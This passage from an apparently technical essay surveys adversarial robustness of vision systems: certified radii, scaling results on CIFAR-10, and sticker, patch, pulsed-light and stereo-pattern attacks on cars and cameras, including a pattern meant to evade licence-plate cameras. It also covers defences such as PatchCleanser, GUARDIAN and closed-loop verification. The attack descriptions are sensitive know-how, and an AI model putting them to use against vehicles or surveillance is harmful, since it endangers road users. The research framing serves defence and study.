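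A better measure of distance would solve this problem, but finding one is hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image. Certificates for rotation or brightness avoid this difficulty by covering only changes that someone has already judged harmless.

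MNIST at 0.4 is an extreme case, because a change that large can almost turn black and white into the same grey. Certified radii for photographs are much smaller. But Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which changes of 25 grey levels reliably fooled people. That is less than the 27 levels that should be safe according to the nearest-class argument, so the distance between sampled images overstates the distance between the classes.

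### Would scale solve it?

The largest test of scale so far is on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to eight grey levels per value. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With perfect artificial data, the main one is

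$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and data set grow, but $E$ remains no matter how much computation is available.

The formulas showed that the previous best model was too large for its amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters beat that model, which had 267 million, using the same training compute. The team's largest run reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. That was three points above the earlier model, but the result was empirical and came with no certificate.

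Further gains would probably take a great deal more computation. The fitted curve levels off near 90%, and the team estimates that reaching human performance, also around 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used. That many operations would take 25,000 data-centre processors about 3,000 years.

I would trust the plateau more than the estimate of what it would take to reach it, because separate evidence supports the plateau. Three members of the team and GPT-4 each classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best model got wrong. Using these four sets of answers, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and many of these seemed to show something else. Those 727 images are 7% of the whole test set, so a perfect score would require giving the original label to images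 whose content had changed.

If people correctly classified every attacked image that the model got right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises this estimate to 96.5% and the model's score to 79.5%. But the attacks were aimed at the network, so nobody knows how people would do against attacks aimed at them. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to detailed photographs also fooled people, and more easily when the attacked network was robust. Better networks might therefore lead to attacks that change the true label more often, which would lower the maximum achievable accuracy.

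The estimate of the resources needed extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method, so a more efficient method would change it.

Since 2024, provable robustness has also improved with scale. LipNeXt, for example, improves with greater width. Smoothing benefits from more data too. In 2020 experiments by Yang, Duan and colleagues, pretraining on other images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 28% to 33% at an $\ell_1$ radius of 4.

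But certified accuracy is still far below accuracy in attack tests. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% on CIFAR-10 for an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.42, which covers $\ell_\infty$ changes of only about two grey levels. Bartoldson and colleagues' model kept 73.7% accuracy under attacks four times as large. The comparison is a bit unfair to LipNeXt, which its designers built for $\ell_2$ attacks, but the gap is clearly large.

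### Which obstacles are permanent?

| Obstacle | What it concerns | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking $\ell_\infty$ radius of smoothing | The method | Certificates that use more than the vote |
| NP-completeness of exact verification | The method, for arbitrary ReLU networks in the worst case | Networks designed to be easy to certify |
| True labels that change inside the ball | The problem, as posed with pixel distance | Smaller balls, or changes defined by their meaning |
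| Trade-off between accuracy and robustness | The problem, if robust features don't predict the label well enough | Nothing, for the same data and threat model |
| Extra training data | The problem, in the models studied, but the amount is finite | More data, or more knowledge built into the model |
| Unknown deployment distribution | The problem | An assumption about how conditions will change |
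| $10^{30}$ operations for CIFAR-10 | Present cost | Better training methods and architectures |

The lack of certified transformers also looks like a current limitation. Brau and colleagues consider the existing bounded versions of attention better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

None of these results proves that robustness to attack and robustness to natural change are incompatible in general. The linear model of Moayeri and colleagues comes closest, because the weights that best resist an attack in that model can rely on correlations that a shift may break. The two aims do conflict there, but how much depends on the correlations in the data.

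People can read a speed-limit sign in light fog, and the faint patterns that fool ordinary networks rarely fool them. This suggests that a sign reader could handle both natural shift and adversarial attack much better than ordinary networks do. It doesn't show that anyone could certify such a reader, because nobody has proved that human vision is robust.

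## What happens to attacked perception outside the laboratory?

An attacker on the street can rarely edit the image a camera produces, but has no reason to keep the changes small. A sticker that covers 2% of a 224-by-224 colour image, and changes each value there by half the range from black to white, has an $\ell_2$ size of about 27, far outside the certified balls for photographs. But the sticker has to work across many distances, angles and lighting conditions.

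Some attackers don't change the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts physical attacks into changes to the scene, light shone into the camera, and changes to the camera. It gives the example of a scratch on the lens that turns a bright light into a streak, which biases distance estimates, so the attack depends on the lighting. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display that interferes with traffic sign classification but is inconspicuous to people.

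### Laboratory attacks on commercial cars

Most research on altered traffic signs tests attacks on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests three published attacks on four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024. The attacks use stickers meant to stop a car from noticing a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The team designed the stickers using two public detectors, without access to the cars' software, and ran each test three times.

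Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, and no attack hid a speed-limit sign. The original papers reported that their attacks carried over to unfamiliar academic models 51.6% of the time on average, but those rates did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. The attack with the highest rate (89.8%) never worked on a car, while the one with the lowest (18.9%) did.

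One possible reason is that the cars store detected signs in memory. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

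If a car has 20 independent chances to detect a speed-limit sign and an attack defeats each one with probability 0.9, the sign stays hidden through all 20 with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. An attack that creates a false sign with probability 0.1 at each chance succeeds at least once about 88% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

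Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car that missed the stop sign has a memory for signs, and all six attacks failed on the one car without a memory.

Fog would probably help the attacker. By the same arithmetic, if fog shortened the range at which the sign is visible and left the car five chances to detect it instead of 20, the sign would stay hidden 59% of the time. The tests took place on sunny afternoons at 5 miles per hour, which gives a car about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 30 miles per hour, it would have less than four seconds. So the low success rate is good evidence about these attacks in easy conditions, but it may understate the risk to a car at normal speed in bad weather.

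Someone who wants to drive past a surveillance camera unnoticed has a similar problem, because the software may need only one clear frame to detect the car. In August 2026 the security professional Bill Swearingen and the video producer Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose systems read licence plates. The pattern is meant to stop the software from recognising a vehicle in the footage, although the camera still records it. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen said they had proved it was effective.

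Swearingen also said that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tested. Success on public models predicted very little about the results in the tests on commercial cars, so the drive past the real camera is more relevant evidence. But the account of that drive comes from Swearingen himself, and Donut Media had not yet released its video when the report appeared. Judging the pattern would require knowing how often the camera missed the car with the pattern and without it.

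### An altered stop sign in fog

The European rules for speed assistance make exceptions for vandalised signs and poor visibility. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested these two conditions together. They used the CARLA driving simulator and five detectors trained on everyday photographs: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR.

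The simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. To pass, the detectors' average confidence that they see a stop sign must reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres away, which is its stopping distance on a dry road. It must then stay above that level. A first set of 972 runs varied cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun, with the sign visible or partly hidden. A second set of 1,056 runs used harsher weather and more obstructions, including signs altered with graffiti or patches. These are some of the runs the paper describes:

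| Stop sign | Conditions | Confidence at 25.55 m | Reliably confident from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | clear | above 0.75 | before 25.55 m |
| Partly hidden by a parked ambulance | clear | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Partly hidden by a tree | heavy rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered contrast, texture and colour | clear | 0.40 | 8 m |
| The same | glare | 0.40 | 8 m |
| The same | dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

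The altered sign failed in all three conditions. Glare made no difference to confidence at the stopping distance, while fog with a low sun reduced it almost to zero. In the "glare" run, the simulator's sun was ten degrees below the horizon, which the paper elsewhere describes as night. Oddly, the detectors became reliable sooner in fog than in clear weather. In the clear run, their confidence rose to about 0.70 at 22.5 metres, then dropped to 0.42 at 16.5 metres.

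A vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour cannot stop within 11 or 12 metres. The paper's formula gives a braking distance of 12.4 metres on a dry road and 37 metres on a wet one, excluding reaction time. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry stopping distance even in heavy rain, so their test is too lenient in those conditions.

The results don't show whether the attack and the fog amplify each other's effects. Testing this would require a run with an unaltered sign in the same fog and light, which isn't among the cases described. The paper also doesn't report what share of the 2,028 runs failed. The parked ambulance, though not an attack, hid the sign about as well as the alteration did in fog.

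The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance. The paper mainly uses disagreement between the models to detect trouble, but here the models agreed closely that there was no sign.

### Patched pedestrians on real streets

An attack can also have a different effect in a new place. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, designed patterned patches to hide a person from each of 11 models: six detectors and five small vision-language models, which return a box around whatever the user describes.

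The researchers designed the patches on ordinary photographs, then tested them on new photographs from the same collections and on 999 street scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. They pasted each patch digitally onto the middle of the person. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the body, they counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square.

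A model could fail by returning no box at all, by putting the box around the patch, or by putting it somewhere else. These are the failure rates for six of the models, with the last two kinds combined:

| Model | No box: ordinary photographs → Waymo | Wrong box: ordinary photographs → Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 72.8% → 81.5% | 5.5% → 4.6% |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector with text prompts) | 49.4% → 8.8% | 14.2% → 53.3% |
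| GDINO-Base (the same, larger) | 29.9% → 1.4% | 25.0% → 38.9% |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 56.7% → 4.6% | 1.0% → 30.8% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (vision-language) | 53.4% → 8.9% | 1.9% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 0% → 0% | 20.1% → 39.7% |

InternVL3-2B failed less often on the street scenes, but most of its failures there were boxes in the wrong place. A model's output format explains part of the pattern. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B produce a marker before a box, and the patch suppresses that marker. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text, so it always gives an answer, and the patch can only make that answer wrong. In unfamiliar scenes, the patches seem to suppress the marker less completely, so a box appears, but in the wrong place.

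Liang and colleagues consider a wrong box more dangerous than a missing one, because the software that plans the vehicle's path can't tell it from a correct detection. This is right for a robot told to find a particular person, since the robot can register that it got no box. For a car, however, a missing box looks the same as an empty road, so either failure can go unnoticed.

The harm from a wrong box depends on where it is. If a pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, and the model puts its box around a patch 25 pixels across, a car that estimates distance from the height of the box will judge the pedestrian to be six times as far away. But the study also counts a box as wrong when its overlap with the person is below 50%, which includes a box around just the head and shoulders, even though a car might still brake correctly for it.

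For some models, the change of scene did more damage than the attack. Without any patch, InternVL3-2B found about 97% of the people in two of the three ordinary collections but only 27.6% of those in the Waymo scenes. The model passed the test with the grey square on 305 of the 999 street scenes, and the patch made it fail on 35.4% of these. It therefore found about 197 people, or 20%, under shift and attack together. Patches designed on street scenes would probably be more effective.

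### Fooling the sensor

A stereo camera measures distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. If the lenses are a distance $B$ apart, the focal length is $f$ pixels, and the point's position differs by $d$ pixels between the images, its distance is

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}.$$

With lenses 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. If the program matches the wrong points and measures a shift of 2.8 pixels, it will place the object 30 metres away. Repeating patterns such as stripes make this mistake more likely, because one stripe looks much like the next.

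In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used this weakness to make obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on a commercial stereo camera, the ZED2. They found the same weakness in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with lidar. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. Existing defences didn't help, so the team proposed one that checks for ambiguous matches.

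The attack needs no trained pattern, and the error can occur without an attacker. The stripes of a fence can have the same effect, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Certifying the neural network that interprets the images would not remove the ambiguity, because the true match and the false one look alike. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related failure, in which flat pictures that look three-dimensional to people also fooled the best depth-estimation methods, whether they used one camera, two cameras or several views.

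Pulsed light interferes even earlier, while the camera is still forming the picture. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges exposures of different lengths to keep both bright and dark areas visible. The merging relies on the light staying constant between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) show in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that a flashing lamp can violate this assumption, with different results on different cameras.

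An iPhone 16 Pro failed most dramatically. Half of its frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same measured brightness, and a quarter were at least 80% darker than under randomly timed flashes. For a Wyze security camera, the figure was about a third in both comparisons. The Wyze also switched on its night lighting in all ten trials under attack, but never under the steady light or the random flashes. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures instead.

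Some of the damage doesn't depend on HDR. The attack also darkened 27% to 30% of frames by at least half on a camera that took single exposures, although it darkened very few by 80%. Distance and other light weakened the attack. On the iPhone, dim ambient light of 27 lux cut the typical change in brightness by about 90%. The attack therefore works mainly at short distances at night.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a parked car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with the lamp three metres in front of its camera. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames. A speed-limit sign in the same scene became brighter, and its contrast with the background rose in every frame, despite the glare around it. OpenPilot's display normally showed a red blocked path when an object was in front of the car, but showed no path during the attack. The researchers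 could see only the display, so they don't know what the software had detected or what a moving car would have done.

Researchers have proposed that HDR cameras discard any exposure whose brightness doesn't fit with the others. In a simulated night-time camera with three exposures, this caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and reduced the typical error in brightness from 60% to 13%. They haven't yet tested it inside a commercial camera. This kind of defence is still promising, because ordinary flickering LED lamps can disturb HDR cameras in the same way.

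### Failures with no attacker

The clearest field evidence about poor visibility comes from an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires driver supervision. On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether the system detects when camera visibility is poor and warns the driver. In March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which will assess whether these warnings leave drivers enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles (Reuters, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*).

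NHTSA has linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal, and is reviewing six more crashes. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that in several of them the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time.

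In the most recent step on record, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the car website Electrek, describes the requests and lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions in the crashes. The agency also asked about a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall.

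Nine incidents among millions of cars aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in poor visibility or how often drivers took over in time. The agency also hasn't yet concluded that the system is defective. But the case shows that a certificate for each image would not be enough, because the driver also needs to know when visibility is too poor for the camera.

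False alarms seem to have done less harm so far. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) says the agency closed that case on 2 July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low. This suggests the stereo attack may be less dangerous than it appears, although an attacker could choose a moment when braking is unusually dangerous.

A very similar failure has occurred in military target recognition. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental US Air Force program trained to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle. On images of several missiles seen from nearly overhead, the program was right only about 25% of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was about 90%. The change of angle was enough to cause this failure without an attack, and the program's high confidence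 gave operators no warning of it.

The error occurred in an experiment and hurt no one, but aircraft routinely encounter new viewing angles. An operator who trusted only detections above a chosen confidence level would still have accepted most of the mistakes. The public account omits the number of images and the type of model.

### Certificates against patches

Useful proofs of robustness are possible for some physical attacks. A sticker can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it leaves the rest of the image unchanged. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) uses this fact to protect any image classifier against a single patch of limited size, placed anywhere in the image.

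The method starts with a set of masks, each of which blanks out one square of the image. The squares overlap enough that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of 32 by 32, which is 2% of the image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 are enough. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 results. If they all have the same label, return it.
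2. If not, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep that mask in place, add every other mask in turn, and classify again.
3. If all of these second results agree with the minority label, return that label.
4. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

If the classifier is right on every version of the clean image with one or two masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the answer. This is because some mask $m^*$ covers the patch. With $m^*$ applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean image, so the classifier gets it right.

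If all the labels in step 1 agree, they match the label from $m^*$, which is correct. Otherwise, when step 2 checks a mask with a wrong minority label, it eventually adds $m^*$, which removes the patch and produces the correct label, so the wrong label fails the check. If the correct label is in the minority, the check on $m^*$ succeeds because the patch stays covered throughout. If the correct label is in the majority, every wrong label fails and step 4 returns the correct one.

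For example, a sticker on a speed-limit sign could make 35 of the masked images look like an 80 and only the one with $m^*$ look like a 50. The majority is wrong, but the final prediction is 50 because the 50 passes its check.

This certificate has no failure probability. Certifying a test image takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each mask and each pair of masks, compared with 10,000 or more for randomized smoothing. A prediction takes 36 runs when the classifier gives the same label under every mask. On ImageNet, the 2022 paper reported 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks that produced the highest loss, and in 2023 reported that certified accuracy against patches covering 3% rose from 58.1% to 62.3%.

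These changes are much larger than pixel certificates allow, at comparable accuracy, but the assumptions are fairly restrictive. Two stickers far apart can defeat masks designed for one. A poster over the whole sign leaves nothing to read. At least one of the masks above will completely cover any sign up to 32 pixels across, so the method can't certify a distant sign in a wide view. The car could crop the image around the sign first, but then the detector that does the cropping would need protection too. The threat model also excludes pulsed light that darkens the whole frame.

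The proof still holds in bad weather, but its condition is harder to meet because the classifier has to recognize the foggy sign with up to 16% of the image hidden. The 2022 figures imply that about a quarter of correct predictions fail this test even on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Fog will probably raise that share, because a classifier that can barely recognize the whole sign is likely to fail when part of it is hidden.

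The published ImageNet figures come from ordinary test images, so they don't show how large this loss would be. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by applying the same masks to the foggy and low-contrast images of ImageNet-C and counting how many they can still certify.

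## Can the rest of the system make up for uncertified perception?

A misread image doesn't always cause an accident. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensing error shouldn't count as a failure if it has no effect on safe driving, such as when a sensor misses an object a mile away or identifies a nearer one in only 59 of 60 frames.

TaxiNet, a small neural network that helps to steer a taxiing aircraft, illustrates the argument well. From an image taken by a camera on the wing, it estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line in metres and its heading error $\theta$ in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle, also in degrees:

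$$\phi=-0.74\,p-0.44\,\theta .$$

Suppose an attack makes every estimate of $p$ too high by 1 metre. The aircraft then settles 1 metre to one side of the centre line. The edges of the runway are 10 metres from that line, so the aircraft is safe even though the network is wrong in every frame.

Errors can also build up. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that makes a taxiing controller fail. They point out that robustness on single images doesn't show how a controller will behave over many steps. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, add that perception errors pass directly into planning and control, and that combining sensors can amplify them. So arguing that a particular system is safe requires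 evidence that it stays safe despite its perception errors.

### A filter on the controls

A safety filter sits between the controller and the steering, and overrides commands that could lead to an unsafe state. Most such filters assume that the system knows its own state exactly. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, drop that assumption. Their method has two steps before deployment and three for every image:

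1. Measure the largest error $e$ that the network makes on unattacked images.
2. Calculate which states the aircraft can still recover from.
3. When an image arrives, use a verification program to bound the network's output over every image within $\epsilon$ of it in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If the attacker changed no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$, the unattacked image is one of these.
4. Widen the bounds by $e$. The true state must now lie inside them.
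5. Check the planned steering against every state inside the bounds. If it is safe for all of them, use it. Otherwise, use the steering whose worst case is best.

If the verified bounds on $p$ run from 5 to 8 metres and $e$ is 0.5 metres, the aircraft is between 4.5 and 8.5 metres from the centre line.

Step 2 uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which treats the problem as a game between the controls and the worst possible disturbances, such as gusts. Let $c(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the edge of the runway, negative if the aircraft has left it. The program solves

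$$V(x)=\min\Big(c(x),\ \max_u\min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big),$$

where $f(x,u,d)$ is the next state under steering $u$ and disturbance $d$. The solution $V(x)$ is the closest the aircraft will ever come to the edge if both sides play perfectly. If it is negative, some sequence of disturbances will push the aircraft off the runway whatever the controls do.

In step 5, the filter then calculates

$$\Phi(u)=\min_{s,\,d}\ V\big(f(s,u,d)\big)$$

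over every state $s$ inside the bounds. It accepts the planned steering if $\Phi(u)\ge 0$, and otherwise picks the $u$ that makes $\Phi(u)$ largest.

Sometimes even the best steering has a negative $\Phi$, because the bounds include states that no steering can keep safe. Rober and colleagues prove that the true state still remains safe, provided that the same direction of steering helps every state within the bounds that is near the edge. The filter then steers as hard as it can in that direction, which is at least as good for the true state as the steering that would have kept it safe.

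The condition fails if the bounds are wide enough to reach both edges of the runway, because a right turn that keeps the aircraft on the runway at the left edge would take it off at the right edge. The width of the bounds depends on the image, so the system has to check the condition as it runs.

In the main experiment, a flight simulator supplied images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the attack could change each pixel value by 0.021, or about five grey levels. From the same starting point, the attacked aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter, although for a few metres the bounds extended beyond the edge and the filter steered fully right. All 100,000 other simulated paths consistent with the images also stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.03 seconds on a desktop processor, well within the 0.1 seconds between the controller's actions.

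A second experiment used distances to four landmarks instead of images. The attack was more effective when the landmarks formed a triangle than when they formed a square, and the filter became more cautious where the attack could do more. It kept all the sample paths safe, but a standard filter did not. In a third, one-dimensional test, Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach a boundary. Two were more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the other broke the safety limit.

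This reduces what perception has to do, because the network's answer may change under attack as long as a program can bound the change. But the method works only if the size of the attack and the way the vehicle moves are known. The theorem covers a single control, and the computation in step 2 grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the aircraft's three variables give a million combinations, and six would give a trillion.

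The greatest difficulty is finding a reliable value for $e$. If engineers measure an error of at most 0.5 metres on clear images but fog makes the network wrong by 3 metres, the bounds may exclude the aircraft's true position, and the filter will not detect this.

Even without fog, a sample can't prove a hard limit on the error. If 10,000 independent test images contain no error larger than $e$, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that larger errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,450 images. At ten images a second, that could still mean one every two and a half minutes.

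### Proving the whole loop safe

Closed-loop verification is an attempt to prove before deployment that the vehicle will stay safe if it starts in any state within some range. This requires knowing every image the camera might produce in each state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with the generator from a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

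They collected 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of simulated runway. The generator takes $p$, $\theta$ and two further numbers, which stand for everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joined to TaxiNet, it forms a single network with four inputs, small enough for a verification program. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Divide the range of positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in all.
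2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next.
4. Mark the cells beyond the edge as unsafe, then any cell that could lead to one of them, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres off centre and pointing straight ahead, and generated images can make TaxiNet report anything from 2 to 4 metres with the correct heading. The steering angle is then between −1.5 and −3.0 degrees, and step 3 keeps every next state that those angles can produce. An error matters only if a sequence of these transitions takes the aircraft off the runway.

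Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is within 10 degrees, the aircraft's possible states shrink to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds. The proof was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge pointing outwards, which probably don't have time to turn.

All of this holds for generated images. The generator produced odd-looking pictures when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so the team cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the possible combinations. The cut was sensible because real cameras don't produce those pictures, but it shows that the engineers choose what the proof covers. A generator with too little variety makes the proof easier and less meaningful. One version the team rejected drew only the gaps between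 the dashes of the centre line.

To check the generator they used, the researchers calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image it can generate. These distances are useful for comparing generators, but they aren't zero, so the proof doesn't strictly cover even the training images. The researchers left other weather and times of day for future work. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original images were 200 by 360 pixels, in colour. Reducing them to 8 by 16 grey pixels cut the number of values from 216,000 to 128.

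Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, make the assumption easier to inspect. The extra inputs to their generator are physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. They apply their verification method to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, with 10,000 cells for distance and speed:

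| Images (32 by 32 pixels) | Generator | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | older adversarial network | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 hours |
| Colour | new physical model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 hours |

The best earlier method had left 38% of the grey cells undecided, and nearly all of the undecided colour cells were ones the team hadn't yet analysed. Most of the unsafe cells provide little information about perception, because with the paper's figures for maximum braking, a car starting in about 32% of this range would hit the obstacle even if it braked fully from the first moment.

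Larger perception networks are still hard to verify. In ten hours of processor time, the method verified 120 cells for a small convolutional network but only 10 for a larger attention-based network that estimated distance more than twice as accurately.

The new generator matches unseen frames better than the old ones, but its typical error over a colour frame is still a Euclidean distance of at least 3. The frames also came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces. COMMIT is similarly limited because it depends on a simulated scene.

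### Refusing unfamiliar images

A system could also detect images unlike its training data and decline to act on them. An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a familiarity score and rejects those below a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then count how many unfamiliar images also pass. Another measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so random guessing gives 50%.

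Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score 25 noisy copies of each image and use the median and spread of those scores, since scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and no attack, one version had an AUROC of 85%, but 46% of unfamiliar images still passed as familiar.

An attacker can make an unfamiliar image look familiar, or make a familiar one look unfamiliar so that the system stops. When an attack changed pixels by up to eight grey levels to raise the familiarity scores of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of a standard detector fell to 3.8%, meaning that an attacked image scored as more familiar than a genuinely familiar one about 96% of the time. The best version of the new method had an AUROC of about 59% against attacks in either direction, only a little better than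 the 50% expected from guessing. These attacks targeted only the underlying score, so an attack on the whole method might lower the AUROC further.

Certified detectors exist, with limits. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) gave early guarantees against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but the method needed shallow networks with low accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, kept an ordinary classifier and added a small certified network that estimates the probability $q$ that an image is familiar. With $K$ classes, the combined probability of label $y$ is

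$$\hat p(y\mid x)=q(x)\,p(y\mid x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

If $q$ is low, the resulting probabilities are spread almost evenly over all labels, however confident the classifier is. With ten classes and a proof that $q$ can't exceed 0.3 anywhere in the ball, no label can have a probability above $0.3+0.7/10=0.37$.

This method kept 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for telling those images from photographs of house numbers was 98% without an attack, and at least 53% under any attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. For a classifier of animals in larger photographs, the guaranteed AUROC was 58% against flowers and 67% against aircraft. But at a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images, neither this method nor any other available in 2021 could guarantee a useful rejection rate under attack. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that make familiar images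 look strange, so it doesn't rule out an attacker stopping the car that way.

Fog is hard for such detectors to detect because it thickens gradually. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports that light fog is barely distinguishable from normal street images, and that detection improves as fog does more harm to the perception model. This is reassuring about accuracy but less so about attacks, because fog can shrink a certified radius while the model's output is still correct.

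Other detectors look for the attack itself. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses the classifier's margin. An attack of size $\epsilon$ that changes the label can move the image at most $\epsilon$ past the border between the two labels, so a Lipschitz constant gives a limit on the margin there. Rejecting every image with a smaller margin catches every successful attack of that size, but it also rejects any clean image near a border.

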